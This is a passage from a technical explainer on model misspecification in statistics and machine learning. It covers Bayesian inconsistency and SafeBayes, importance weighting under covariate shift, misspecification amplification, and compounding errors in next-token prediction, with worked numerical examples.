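In the correct-model version, the noise has a variance of 1/40. In the wrong-model version, a coin toss determines whether each data point follows the equation with a noise variance of 1/20 or has all its inputs and its output set to zero. The closest model in both versions has four inputs, coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40. It also has the right average of y at every input, so a learner that found it would have the smallest possible squared error. The model class is wrong only in that it cannot represent noise that varies with the input.

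Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. With the correct model, Bayesian inference did very well, and adding another 50 useless inputs made almost no difference. With the wrong model, the posterior favoured candidates with many useless inputs. Over the first 100 or so observations, the average squared error was about three times that of the closest model, and the learner also underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but this took far more data with 100 inputs than with 50. A theorem guarantees recovery when the number of inputs is finite. Its conditions fail when the number is unlimited, and they take the trend as a strong sign that the posterior would then never recover. They haven't proved this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford proved it in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

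The failure still occurred under most of the changes that Grünwald and van Ommen tried. It occurred with a uniform prior on p and with other distributions of inputs, and in a weaker form when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. One prior from the literature prevented it, but the failure returned when they raised the share of easy points. Common non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model, including some forms of cross-validation, also had serious trouble with these data. However, Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose the data to cause the failure.

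All of these errors occur on new data from the training distribution. The experiments therefore show that a wrong noise model can harm predictions without any shift in inputs, and an ordinary held-out test would reveal this kind of failure.

### Non-convex model classes

The posterior in these experiments does well on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that a prediction gave to the actual outcome. Andrew Barron showed in 1998 that, even if the model class is wrong, the total log loss of the posterior predictive exceeds that of the closest model by only a small amount on average, typically about (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters in the smallest candidate that contains the closest model. For a single Gaussian regression model, a log loss close to the minimum also implies a squared error close to the minimum, so one would expect the posterior to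 do well on squared error too.

But the posterior predictive is an average over many models, and it need not resemble any of them. In the polynomial experiment, every term except the intercept vanishes at x = 0, so the complex models nearly agree there and their average is narrow. At other inputs they disagree, which widens the average. The mixture behaves like a model with noise that is absent at zero and present elsewhere, which no single candidate can do. Its mean is wrong at most other inputs, but this adds less log loss than the mixture saves on the easy points.

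For about the first 100 observations in the main experiment, the posterior predictive had a lower total log loss than the closest model in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data. At around 90 observations, the lead was so large that the learner's own model and prior gave it a probability below e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion. A learner that tracked this lead could have detected that something was wrong.

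This can only happen if the model class is non-convex. A class of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The coin model with only the values 1/4 and 3/4 is non-convex, because an equal mixture of the two predicts heads with probability 1/2. Allowing every value between 1/4 and 3/4 makes it convex. Gaussian regression models are non-convex because the average of two Gaussians centred on different lines can have two humps, even though the average of the lines themselves is another straight line. A convex version would have to allow any mixture of Gaussians at each input, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

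Convexity also limits how often a bad candidate gets lucky. Consider the ratio of a rival's likelihood to that of the best candidate. If the best candidate is the truth, this ratio has an expected value of 1, because

∫ g(y) [p(y | θ) / g(y)] dy = ∫ p(y | θ) dy = 1.

The same holds for the product of the ratios over n observations. The chance that a particular rival is ahead by a factor of K is therefore at most 1/K, however large n is.

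With a wrong model, g no longer cancels, and the expected ratio can exceed 1. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the expected likelihood ratio of the 1/4 model to the 3/4 model is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4 for one flip and 1.4ⁿ for n flips, so the bound no longer holds. This cannot happen in a convex class. If a rival had an expected ratio above 1, mixing a little of it into the closest distribution would raise the average log-likelihood. The mixture would belong to the class and be closer to the truth than the closest member, a contradiction.

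Van Ommen's thesis distinguishes benign misspecification from bad misspecification. Misspecification is benign if no mixture of candidates is closer to the truth than the best single candidate. It is bad if, over a range of sample sizes, the posterior predictive has a real chance of differing substantially from every candidate. A non-convex class makes bad misspecification possible, but whether it occurs also depends on where the truth lies.

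### The tempered posterior

A common repair is to give the data less weight. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

p_w(θ | D) = p(D | θ)^w p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′)^w p(θ′) dθ′.

With w = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with w = 0 it is the prior. Values below 1 widen the posterior, while values above 1 narrow it and give the cold posteriors some researchers have used with neural networks.

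In the two-group example, w = 0.1 gives θ a posterior variance of 10/n, which is exactly right. Choosing w is harder when there are several parameters. Suppose a model estimates two means and assumes a variance of 1 for both sets of measurements, but the actual variances are 10 and 1. The right w is then 0.1 for the first mean and 1 for the second. Jewson notes that, in general, no single learning rate can match the sandwich covariance for all parameters, and describes methods that change the shape of the log-likelihood instead. Jewson also lists several ways to choose w, some of which aim for the right coverage under repeated sampling, while others match the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted copies of the data.

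Tempering helps less with the fair coin. Multiplying the log-odds by w = 0.1 reduces their standard deviation after 10,000 flips from 110 to 11, but log-odds of 11 still correspond to odds of about 60,000 to one. To keep the learner undecided as the number of flips n grows, w would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

For a fixed w above zero, the log-odds between two parameters grow like wn times the difference in their KL divergences. The closest parameter stays the same, and the posterior only approaches it more slowly. Tempering can therefore correct overconfidence about the closest parameter or help a learner find it sooner, but it cannot help if that parameter predicts badly on new inputs.

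### SafeBayes

Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses the learning rate, w, from the data. For each of several values of w, it goes through the observations in order, computing the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and measuring its loss on the next one. It then picks the w with the lowest total loss.

SafeBayes scores each value of w by E[−log p(yᵢ | θ)], the log loss of individual parameter settings averaged over the tempered posterior. This penalises a posterior that does well only by mixing settings that are bad on their own. The more obvious score, the log loss of the posterior predictive, −log E[p(yᵢ | θ)], averages the probabilities before taking the log. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, it leads to values of w near 1 and doesn't solve the problem, since the posterior predictive already has a low log loss there. Suppose the posterior is evenly split between two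 settings, which give the observed outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their mixture gives it a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.69, while the average of their separate log losses is 1.20. When the posterior is concentrated, the two scores are nearly equal.

In the wrong-model experiment with 50 inputs, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and soon settled on models of about the right size. To reach a given squared error, it needed about twice as many observations as in the correct-model experiment, which is expected when half the points carry almost no information. In the correct-model experiment, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference. It did better in another experiment with a correct model, because the prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones.

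Grünwald and van Ommen tested four versions of SafeBayes. One was not competitive and sometimes did worse than ordinary Bayesian inference, and none of the other three was consistently best. Choosing w by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others, also worked when they scored predictions by squared error, but failed badly when they used log loss. SafeBayes therefore improves less on simpler methods than on the ordinary posterior.

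The theory behind SafeBayes guarantees convergence to the closest distribution only if the ratio between the densities of any two candidates is bounded, which is not the case for Gaussian regression models. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors computed along the way, whereas the better results in the experiments did not depend on averaging.

Computation is another obstacle. The main experiments tried 25 values of w, and each value required a new posterior after every observation. Linear regression has exact formulas for these posteriors, but for a large neural network, computing even one posterior exactly is infeasible.

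SafeBayes is also useful only for some goals. For low log loss on data from the training distribution, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend the ordinary posterior predictive, even when the model is wrong. A smaller learning rate helps when the goal is low squared error or an accurate estimate of that error, provided the model class contains a member that is good at this task.

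## Why a wrong model that fits the training data fails on other inputs

For a model that predicts y from x, the closest parameter depends on which inputs occur in training. Write D(x, θ) for the KL divergence, at a single input x, from the true distribution of y to the one the model predicts with parameters θ. The closest parameter minimises the average

∫ p_train(x) D(x, θ) dx.

Inputs that never occur in training do not count at all in this average. The misspecification explanation builds on this in four steps:

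1. No member of the model class matches the real relation at every input the model will meet.
2. With enough data, training finds the member that is closest to the truth on the training inputs.
3. Which member is closest depends on the distribution of those inputs.
4. The new inputs fall where that member predicts badly.

If all four hold, the model does worse on the new inputs than it did in training. More data of the same kind will not help, because it only brings the learner closer to the same parameter.

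### A line fitted to a curve

Suppose the real relation is y = x² plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model is a straight line with Gaussian noise of unknown size, and the training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1. The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), so it is y = x − 1/6.

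The line is a decent approximation on the training inputs. It is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle, and its average squared error against the true curve is 1/180, or about 0.0056. Since a line cannot represent curvature, the learner treats the curvature as extra noise. Its estimate of the noise standard deviation settles at √(0.01 + 1/180), or about 0.125, instead of 0.1.

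On inputs between 2 and 3, the same line has an average squared error of about 17.3, roughly 3,100 times its error over the training range (the next section gives general bounds on this growth). At x = 3 the true value is 9 and the line predicts 2.83, a gap of 6.17. After 100 measurements, when the posterior still allows for some uncertainty about the slope, this gap is about 37 of the learner's predictive standard deviations. With unlimited data the standard deviation falls to 0.125 everywhere and the gap is about 49 standard deviations, so more data make the prediction more confident but no more accurate.

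The class does contain a line that fits the new inputs well. If the training inputs had been spread evenly between 2 and 3, the closest line would have been y = 5x − 37/6, also with an average squared error of 1/180 on that range. Between 0 and 1, that line does as badly as y = x − 1/6 does between 2 and 3. No single line fits both ranges well, and the training data come from only one of them. Machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has used a similar example to discuss how wrong models distort inferences about hidden quantities.

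Suppose the learner fits parabolas instead of lines, with training inputs still between 0 and 1. After 100 measurements, its prediction at x = 3 has a standard error of 0.83, because a small error in the estimated curvature grows quickly outside the range of the data. The standard error falls to 0.08 after 10,000 measurements and keeps shrinking with more data, while the line's prediction stays wrong by about 6.17.

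### Why the training inputs matter less when the class is correct

Feng and Tian (2024) prove in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning that when the model class is correct, the best-fitting parameter does not depend on the distribution of inputs. If some parameter θ₀ reproduces the true distribution of y at every input, then D(x, θ₀) is zero for every x. The KL divergence is never negative, so no other parameter does better at any single input or on any average over inputs. The same θ₀ therefore minimises the integral above for every training distribution. The training inputs must still vary enough to determine θ₀. For example, measurements at a single x cannot determine a line.

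When the model class is wrong, no parameter makes D(x, θ) zero everywhere. Reducing it at some inputs usually raises it at others, and the distribution of the training inputs determines the trade-off. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) defines one parameter that minimises the average squared error on training inputs and another that minimises it on test inputs. The two are equal if the class contains the true regression function, and may differ if it doesn't. In the line-and-curve example, the closest line depends on the input distribution only through the averages of x, x² and x³, so a shift that preserves these averages doesn't change the line.

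### Importance weighting

The standard analysis of this problem is by Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It concerns situations such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. Shimodaira's remedy is to multiply each observation's log-likelihood by a weight that depends on its input. If the model is misspecified, the best weight in large samples is the ratio of the two input densities,

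r(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x).

If the model is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood, which weights all observations equally, gives the smallest expected KL divergence on the population's inputs.

Weighting by this ratio is called importance weighting. It works because the training density cancels:

∫ p_train(x) r(x) D(x, θ) dx = ∫ p_test(x) D(x, θ) dx.

A suitably weighted average over training inputs equals a plain average over test inputs, so a learner can aim for the parameter that fits best on the test inputs without seeing any test outputs.

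Suppose the test inputs in the example also lie between 0 and 1 but have density 2x, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. The weight is then r(x) = 2x. The unweighted line, y = x − 1/6, has an average squared error of 1/180 on these inputs, the same as in training, because its errors are symmetric around x = 1/2. Weighted training gives y = 1.2x − 0.3, which cuts the test error to 1/300. The steeper line fits the curve better near 1 and worse near 0.

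However, the weighted line has an error of 1/100 on the original training inputs, so an ordinary held-out test would lead us to choose the unweighted line, which is the wrong choice for the test inputs. Weighting the held-out errors by r(x) reverses the ranking. Kimura and Hino show that this weighted cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the test error, but they also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which such estimates were consistently too low.

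The method has a Bayesian version, which Shimodaira also considered. Each example's likelihood is raised to the power of its own weight:

p(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ)^r(x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, θ)^r(x₂) × …

The weighted posterior resembles the tempered posterior of the previous section, except that each example has its own learning rate. Unlike a single learning rate, separate rates can change which parameter the posterior approaches. In the example, the weighted posterior concentrates around y = 1.2x − 0.3. In *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, Iba and Yano (2021) call such a distribution a quasi-posterior and derive a way to estimate its predictive accuracy from a single run of the usual sampling algorithm, even though the likelihood used to fit the model differs from the one used to score it.

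### Large and uncertain weights

Importance weighting discards most of the data when the test inputs are rare in training. Suppose that 99% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, 1% lie between 2 and 3, and all test inputs lie between 2 and 3. The unweighted line is then about y = 1.67x − 0.48, with an average squared error of 7.8 on the test inputs. Importance weighting gives weight 100 to the examples between 2 and 3 and weight zero to the rest. In a sample of 1,000, this reduces the error to around 0.01, but the weighted fit relies on only about ten examples.

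A common compromise is to raise the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which pulls extreme weights towards one. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, work out the large-sample behaviour of linear regression for each power. Every power leads to the same coefficients if the model is correct, but the limit can change with the power if the model is wrong. In that case, only the full ratio is sure to lead to the best coefficients for the test inputs. With test density 2x and a power of one half, the limit in the example is roughly y = 1.11x − 0.24. Its test error is 0.0038, so a power of one half gives about 80% of the improvement that the full ratio gives.

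The best power depends on how wrong the model is, which the user rarely knows. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit the model with several powers and average the results, choosing the mixture from the data. They prove that when the model is wrong, this average does as well as the best possible mixture in large samples. They also prove that when the model is correct, the average moves towards ordinary least squares, given a suitable penalty. Kimura and Hino also describe another option, which limits how large the weights can get by dividing the test density by a blend of the training and test densities.

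The ratio is also usually unknown. It can be estimated from unlabelled test inputs, but Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi point out that the estimate tends to converge slowly and that its errors carry over into the fitted model. Their method adds a flexible estimate of the regression function, and the result converges to the right parameter if either the ratio estimate or the regression estimate converges to the truth. Someone who trusted the flexible estimate could predict with it directly, so the correction makes most sense for people who want a simple model for another reason, such as interpretability.

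### How well unweighted training does with a correct class

If misspecification is what makes ordinary training unreliable under covariate shift, then ordinary training should do well when the class contains the truth. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove this for a large set of problems. They compare the log loss of the fitted model on test inputs with that of the true parameter. With n training examples and d parameters, the excess is at most a constant times

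Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n is large enough.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs (S stands for source and T for target). For a correct model, the Fisher information equals V from the previous section, the curvature of the KL divergence at the true parameter. The inverse, I_S⁻¹, measures how uncertain the estimated parameters are after training, and I_T measures how much errors in them increase the KL divergence on the test inputs. The trace, Tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Without a shift, the two matrices are equal and the trace is d.

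Ge and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the worst expected excess loss over true parameters in a small region is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), up to small variations in the trace. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst case, apart from constants and the logarithm. Shimodaira had shown only that maximum likelihood was the best of the weighted methods in the limit of large samples.

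For parabolas with training inputs between 0 and 1, the trace is 3 if the test inputs have the same distribution and 3,171 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 3. With noise of 0.1, the average squared error on the new inputs is then about 31.7/n, or 0.03 after 1,000 measurements. The shift multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by about 1,000, whereas with the wrong model class no amount of data would be enough.

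Weighting a correct model also wastes some data. Ge and colleagues show that their bound for the weighted estimator is never smaller than the one for ordinary maximum likelihood. With parabolas and test density 2x, the trace is 3 without weights and the corresponding quantity is 3.43 with them, so weighted training needs about 14% more data to reach the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues also prove that when the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood sometimes converges to the wrong parameter while the weighted version finds the right one, provided that the density ratio is bounded. They show that weighting is minimax optimal too, but only in some cases they constructed for the purpose.

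The theorem for correct models requires a smooth loss, training inputs that determine all the parameters, and a training loss with a single minimum, although Ge and colleagues relax this last condition in one example. The guarantee can also require a very large sample. In linear regression with a big shift in the average input, the required sample size grows like d³.

Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relation. Their theorem gives only limited support for applying the result to such models, because it assumes that the model class contains the truth exactly, and because a neural network's loss typically has many minima. A close approximation on the training inputs is also not enough. The straight line is never off by more than 1/6 between 0 and 1, yet it fails outside that range.

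### More flexible model classes

Most of these results concern model classes with a fixed number of parameters. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) ask whether the problem goes away in more flexible classes. They study kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a sum of similarity functions centred on the training inputs and penalises complicated functions. The similarity function, or kernel, determines the class. A linear kernel gives straight lines, a Gaussian kernel gives very flexible smooth curves, and neural tangent kernels give functions related to those of wide neural networks.

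Their main theorem is that, as data accumulate and the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate, the fitted function approaches the projection of the true regression function onto the model class. The projection is the function in the class with the smallest average squared distance from the true one, and in unweighted training that average is taken over the training inputs. Their bound on the fitted function's distance from the best function for the test inputs therefore has two parts. The first part shrinks as the sample grows, but the second, which is the distance between the projections for the training and test inputs, does not depend on the sample size. Importance weighting removes the second part.

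If the class contains the true function, both projections equal that function, and the second part is zero even without weighting. Making the class more flexible brings it closer to containing the true function, but a class with very many parameters can still exclude it. Gogolashvili and colleagues list several such classes, including neural tangent kernels of finite width and additive models, which cannot represent interactions between inputs.

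Gaussian kernels are universal, meaning that functions in the class can approximate any function with a finite average square as closely as one likes. If the true function is outside the class, no member is closest to it, because a better approximation always exists, so the theorem about projections does not directly apply. The effect can still appear in a finite sample. Gogolashvili and colleagues simulated data from the function exp(−1/x^(2k)), with training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5. For k = 1 the function is smooth, and unweighted training with a Gaussian kernel did slightly better than weighted training. For k = 25 the function is almost a step, which smooth curves approximate poorly, and weighting helped. Weighting also clearly helped when they fitted a straight line to the smooth function.

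Dockès and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They trained models to predict smoking status on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 with a different mix of ages. Reweighting the training examples to match the test ages improved a linear model but made gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, slightly worse. Gradient boosting was more accurate than the linear model with or without the age shift. This fits the theory, since reweighting doesn't help a model that already captures the relation and costs it some precision.

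Even gradient boosting, the flexible model, did worse when it was trained on a different age group from the one it was tested on. Misspecification may not be the reason, because the test group would have been less common in training, and the relation between the measurements and smoking may itself change with age.

### Inputs that never occur in training

A more flexible model mostly helps within the range of the data. Suppose a learner divides the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal pieces and fits a separate line to y = x² on each. With plenty of data, no prediction between 0 and 1 is off by more than 0.002, so changing how often those inputs occur can't do much harm. But if the learner extends the last line to x = 3, it predicts 4.8 instead of 9. That error is still about two thirds as large as the error from a single line fitted to the whole interval.

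Importance weighting cannot fix this. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the test inputs between 2 and 3, the test density is zero at every training input, so every training example gets a weight of zero. The weighted loss is then zero for every line, so it cannot be used to choose between them. At the test inputs, the density ratio is infinite, which Feng and Tian describe as "not fixable in general".

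Dockès and colleagues give a medical example. A dataset with few women can be reweighted to match the general population, but a dataset of men alone cannot, because it contains no women to weight more heavily. If the link between symptoms and heart failure differs between the sexes, nothing in the data shows how. Any prediction for women then depends on an assumption about what carries over from men.

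A correct model class is an assumption of this kind. Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the density ratio to be bounded, which is why parabolas fitted between 0 and 1 can predict accurately at x = 3. But confirming that the relation is still a parabola there requires measurements from the new range or knowledge from elsewhere, such as a physical law.

### Shifts that do little harm

A misspecified model may also do well on new inputs. The line y = x − 1/6 crosses the curve y = x² at about x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. If the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.85, the line's average squared error is 0.0006, about a ninth of its training error. The model class is still wrong, but the inputs have shifted to a region where the line approximates the curve well.

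Whether a wrong model fails on other inputs also depends on which part of it is wrong. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, like Gogolashvili and colleagues, call a model class correct if it contains the true regression function, whatever the noise looks like. Suppose that y = 1 + 2x plus noise whose standard deviation is 0.1(1 + x), while the model assumes the same noise level everywhere. With enough data from inputs between 0 and 1, least squares still finds the line y = 1 + 2x, so it also predicts the average y correctly at x = 3.

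The learner's uncertainty estimates are too small after the shift. It estimates the standard deviation of the noise as 0.15, which is about right on average in training, but at x = 3 the true value is 0.4. An interval that should contain 95% of new measurements there contains about 55%. This is a failure if the user needs a reliable margin of error, but not if they need only the average.

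## How much a shift in inputs can magnify a model's error

In the previous section, a line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1 had about 3,100 times its training error on inputs between 2 and 3. This ratio has no general limit if the new inputs never occur in training, but it does have one if they occur rarely. Philip Amortila, Tongyi Cao and Akshay Krishnamurthy examine that limit in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They call the growth of a wrong model's error under such a shift "misspecification amplification".

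### The bound for least squares

The limit depends on two numbers, C and ε. C is the largest value of the density ratio p_test(x) / p_train(x) over all inputs. For example, C is 100 if all the test inputs come from a region that holds 1% of the training inputs, and both sets are spread evenly within it. The worst-case pointwise error defined earlier is ε, so some predictor in the class is within ε of the true regression function at every input.

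Suppose that the class has M predictors, that n training examples are available, and that all outputs and predictions lie between −1 and 1. Amortila and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares predictor has an average squared error on the test inputs of at most

C × [3ε² + 56 log(M/δ) / (3n)].

The expression in brackets bounds the error on the training inputs. The class contains a predictor whose average squared error on those inputs is at most ε², and least squares cannot do much worse. The factor C accounts for the change from training to test inputs, because no input has more than C times as much weight in the test average as in the training average.

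More data shrinks the term with n but not the term with ε², because even the predictor that fits the training inputs best may have its error concentrated where the test inputs fall. With a million predictors, ε = 0.05 and δ = 5%, the two terms are equal at about 42,000 examples. After that, more data can at most halve the bound.

The previous section also described a line fitted to y = x² when 99% of the training inputs lay between 0 and 1 and the rest between 2 and 3. All test inputs lay between 2 and 3. Here C is 100. The fitted line has an average squared error of 0.12 in training and 7.8 on the test inputs, 64 times as much. The line y = 3x − 1 is never off by more than 1 on either range, and its test error is only 0.37. Training does not produce this line because its training error is also 0.37, three times that of the fitted line.

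### A case that reaches the limit

With unlimited data, the test error of least squares is at most Cε². In the curve example, ε is 1, so the limit is 100, far above the actual error of 7.8. Amortila and colleagues construct a case where the error comes arbitrarily close to the limit.

The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the true average output is 0.5 everywhere. The model class has only two predictors, A and B. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, A predicts 0.55 everywhere. B predicts 0.5 for inputs above 0.01 and, say, 0.99 for inputs below 0.01. All test inputs lie below 0.01.

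| Predictor | Error on 99% of training inputs | Error on the other 1% | Average squared error in training | Average squared error on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |

With enough data, least squares selects B, whose mean squared test error is 96 times that of A. As B's error on the 1% approaches 0.5, its mean squared test error approaches 0.25, which is 100 times that of A. If B's error on the 1% rose above 0.5, least squares would select A.

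More data makes the outcome worse here. The training errors of A and B differ by only 0.0001, so with 2,000 examples, noise in the outputs largely determines which one fits better, and least squares picks B only slightly more than half the time. With two million examples, it picks B about 98% of the time.

Importance weighting would choose A, but it requires knowing where the test inputs lie. Amortila and colleagues also consider methods that don't require this. Averaging the two predictors helps somewhat. When B's error is 0.5, the best mixture on the training data is half of each, and its test error is 0.076, still 30 times A's. Minimising the largest error instead of the average error fails because of noise. If an output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, a prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, while the correct average, 0.25, is sometimes off by 0.75.

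### Disagreement-based regression

Predictor B wins by being slightly better on 99% of the inputs, where A is also nearly right. Amortila and colleagues therefore propose disagreement-based regression, which ignores small differences of this kind:

1. Set a threshold τ, normally 3ε.
2. For every pair of predictors f and g, keep only the training examples where their predictions differ by at least τ.
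3. On those examples, subtract the total squared error of g from that of f.
4. Give f the worst score it gets against any rival g.
5. Return the predictor whose worst score is lowest.

In the example, τ is 0.15. A and B differ by 0.05 on 99% of the inputs, so the method drops those examples. On the remaining 1% they differ by 0.44, and A is much more accurate there. The method keeps about 20 of the 2,000 training examples, which is enough to pick A about 99% of the time.

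The general argument is similar. Let f̄ be a predictor within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever another predictor differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, it must be off by at least 2ε, so f̄ is more accurate there. Apart from noise, f̄ therefore never does worse in a comparison. The predictor that the method returns must do nearly as well as f̄ when the two are compared, so they can only rarely differ by 3ε or more. Where they differ by less, the returned predictor is within 4ε of the truth.

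This gives a test error of at most 17ε² plus a term proportional to C log(M/δ)/n. The shift now multiplies only the second term, which vanishes with more data. This bound improves on the least-squares limit of Cε² only if C is above 17. A threshold of 2ε lowers the factor of 17 to 10, but the second term then shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. Amortila and colleagues do not know the best possible factor.

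The guarantee assumes a finite class, bounded outputs, a finite C and a regression function that stays the same after the shift. Because C must be finite, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that never occur in training. The method also needs a value for ε. Users rarely know it, but they can find a suitable threshold from the data. They run the method with a series of thresholds, each twice the last, and keep every predictor with a nearly optimal score at each one. They then choose the smallest threshold for which at least one predictor was kept at that threshold and at every larger one. The resulting guarantee is almost as good as with a known ε.

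The larger obstacle is computation. The method compares every predictor with every other, and its threshold makes the objective jump as predictions change, so the usual optimisation methods don't apply. Amortila and colleagues write that the method "does not appear to be computationally tractable". They report no experiments, on neural networks or otherwise, and leave open how common amplification is in practice.

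Simulations with other methods at least show that the problem is easy to produce. *TILT* (2026) fits straight lines to a cubic curve with an added local ripple, and ordinary least squares extrapolates poorly into the test region. It also applies a deliberately misspecified neural network to a high-dimensional problem, where its correction for covariate shift helps most when the shift is large.

### Models that generate their own inputs

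A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A small error can therefore lead to text unlike anything in training, and the model then makes further errors as it continues that text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how this accumulation of errors depends on misspecification.

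Error here is the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution over whole texts and the model's distribution, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. If the model class contains the true distribution, ordinary next-token training has an error bound that does not grow with the length of the text, H. If the class is misspecified, its best member can have an error of at most ε² while the trained model's error grows in proportion to ε²H, up to a ceiling. For a text of 1,000 tokens, training can therefore magnify the error by a factor on the order of 1,000.

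Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a different estimator keeps the amplification to a constant factor. Like disagreement-based regression, it searches for the candidate with the best worst-case comparison, which makes it impractical. Any method that only adds up a loss for each token has a worst-case factor at least proportional to H. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simplified class of language models, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard. These are worst-case results, so they don't determine how much of a real language model's error comes from misspecification.

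### Learners that choose their own training data

Measurements can be expensive, so some learners choose which inputs to measure. In Bayesian adaptive design, the learner picks the input with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the measurement should narrow the posterior on average. For a straight line with noise of standard deviation σ, this gain is

½ log(1 + s(x)²/σ²),

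where s(x) is the standard deviation of the line's height at x, given the measurements so far.

As in the five-measurement example at the start, s(x) depends on the inputs but not on the measured outputs. The learner could therefore choose all its inputs before measuring anything, and no sign of curvature in the results would change its choices. Since s(x) is always largest at one end of the allowed range, the learner measures only at the ends. This is efficient if the relation is a line, because distant points determine the slope best.

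Suppose instead that the relation is y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² and the test inputs are spread evenly between −4 and 4. With plenty of data, random sampling gives the line y = 2x − 1.67, with an average squared error of 5.7. Measuring equally often at −4 and 4 gives y = 2x − 7, which is exactly right at both ends but has an average squared error of 34.1.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested how this affects learning. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements, each with a different quadratic curve and with test inputs spread evenly between 0 and 100. When the learner fitted quadratic or cubic curves, which can match the true curve, adaptive design improved its predictions faster than random sampling, and both reached the same accuracy by the end. When it fitted straight lines,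 adaptive design produced worse final predictions than random sampling.

The loss was greater when the best line had a larger KL divergence from the truth. Worse inputs can't explain this, because the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the true curve. The same unrepresentative inputs cause a greater loss when the model is further from the truth.

Sloman and colleagues also found that the bias disappeared when the model assumed a noise standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the correct 100. The largest divergence between the truth and the best model fell from 4.44 to 1.85. When they kept the inputs chosen under the original noise level and changed only the assumed noise, the bias still almost disappeared, so the improvement came almost entirely from wider predictions rather than better inputs. They scored predictions by log-likelihood, which penalises an error less when the prediction is wide.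 With plenty of data, the assumed noise doesn't affect which line best fits a given set of inputs, so this remedy makes a learner less overconfident but does little to correct its average prediction. They acknowledge that it also makes the learner slower to draw conclusions from its data.

The effect also appeared in a simulation of people choosing whether to accept gambles. The learner used a model in which people maximise expected utility, and could choose among 200 gambles to offer. When the simulated people did maximise expected utility, it learned faster with adaptive design. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, adaptive design led to worse predictions than random sampling. The link between the degree of misspecification and the size of the bias was weaker than for the lines.

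### How estimation error can offset or worsen model error

A learner's error has two sources, since the best model in the class is wrong and the learner may not have found that model. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show how they combine. Let f* be the true regression function, f̂ the fitted model and f̄ the member of the class with the smallest average squared error on the test inputs. The fitted model's average squared error on the test inputs is the sum of three parts:

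- misspecification bias, the average of (f̄ − f*)²
- estimation bias, the average of (f̂ − f̄)²
- error amplification or de-amplification, twice the average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

Only misspecification bias does not depend on the training data. The product in the last part is positive where the two errors have the same sign and negative where they have opposite signs. Suppose the true value at some input is 10 and the best model predicts 8. A fitted model that predicts 7 has a squared error of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A fitted model that predicts 9 is equally far from the best model, but its squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1.

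In the example with predictors A and B, A is the best model on the test inputs and B is the fitted model. Both predict too high, so B's test error of 0.240 is the sum of 0.0025 from misspecification, 0.194 from estimation and 0.044 from amplification.

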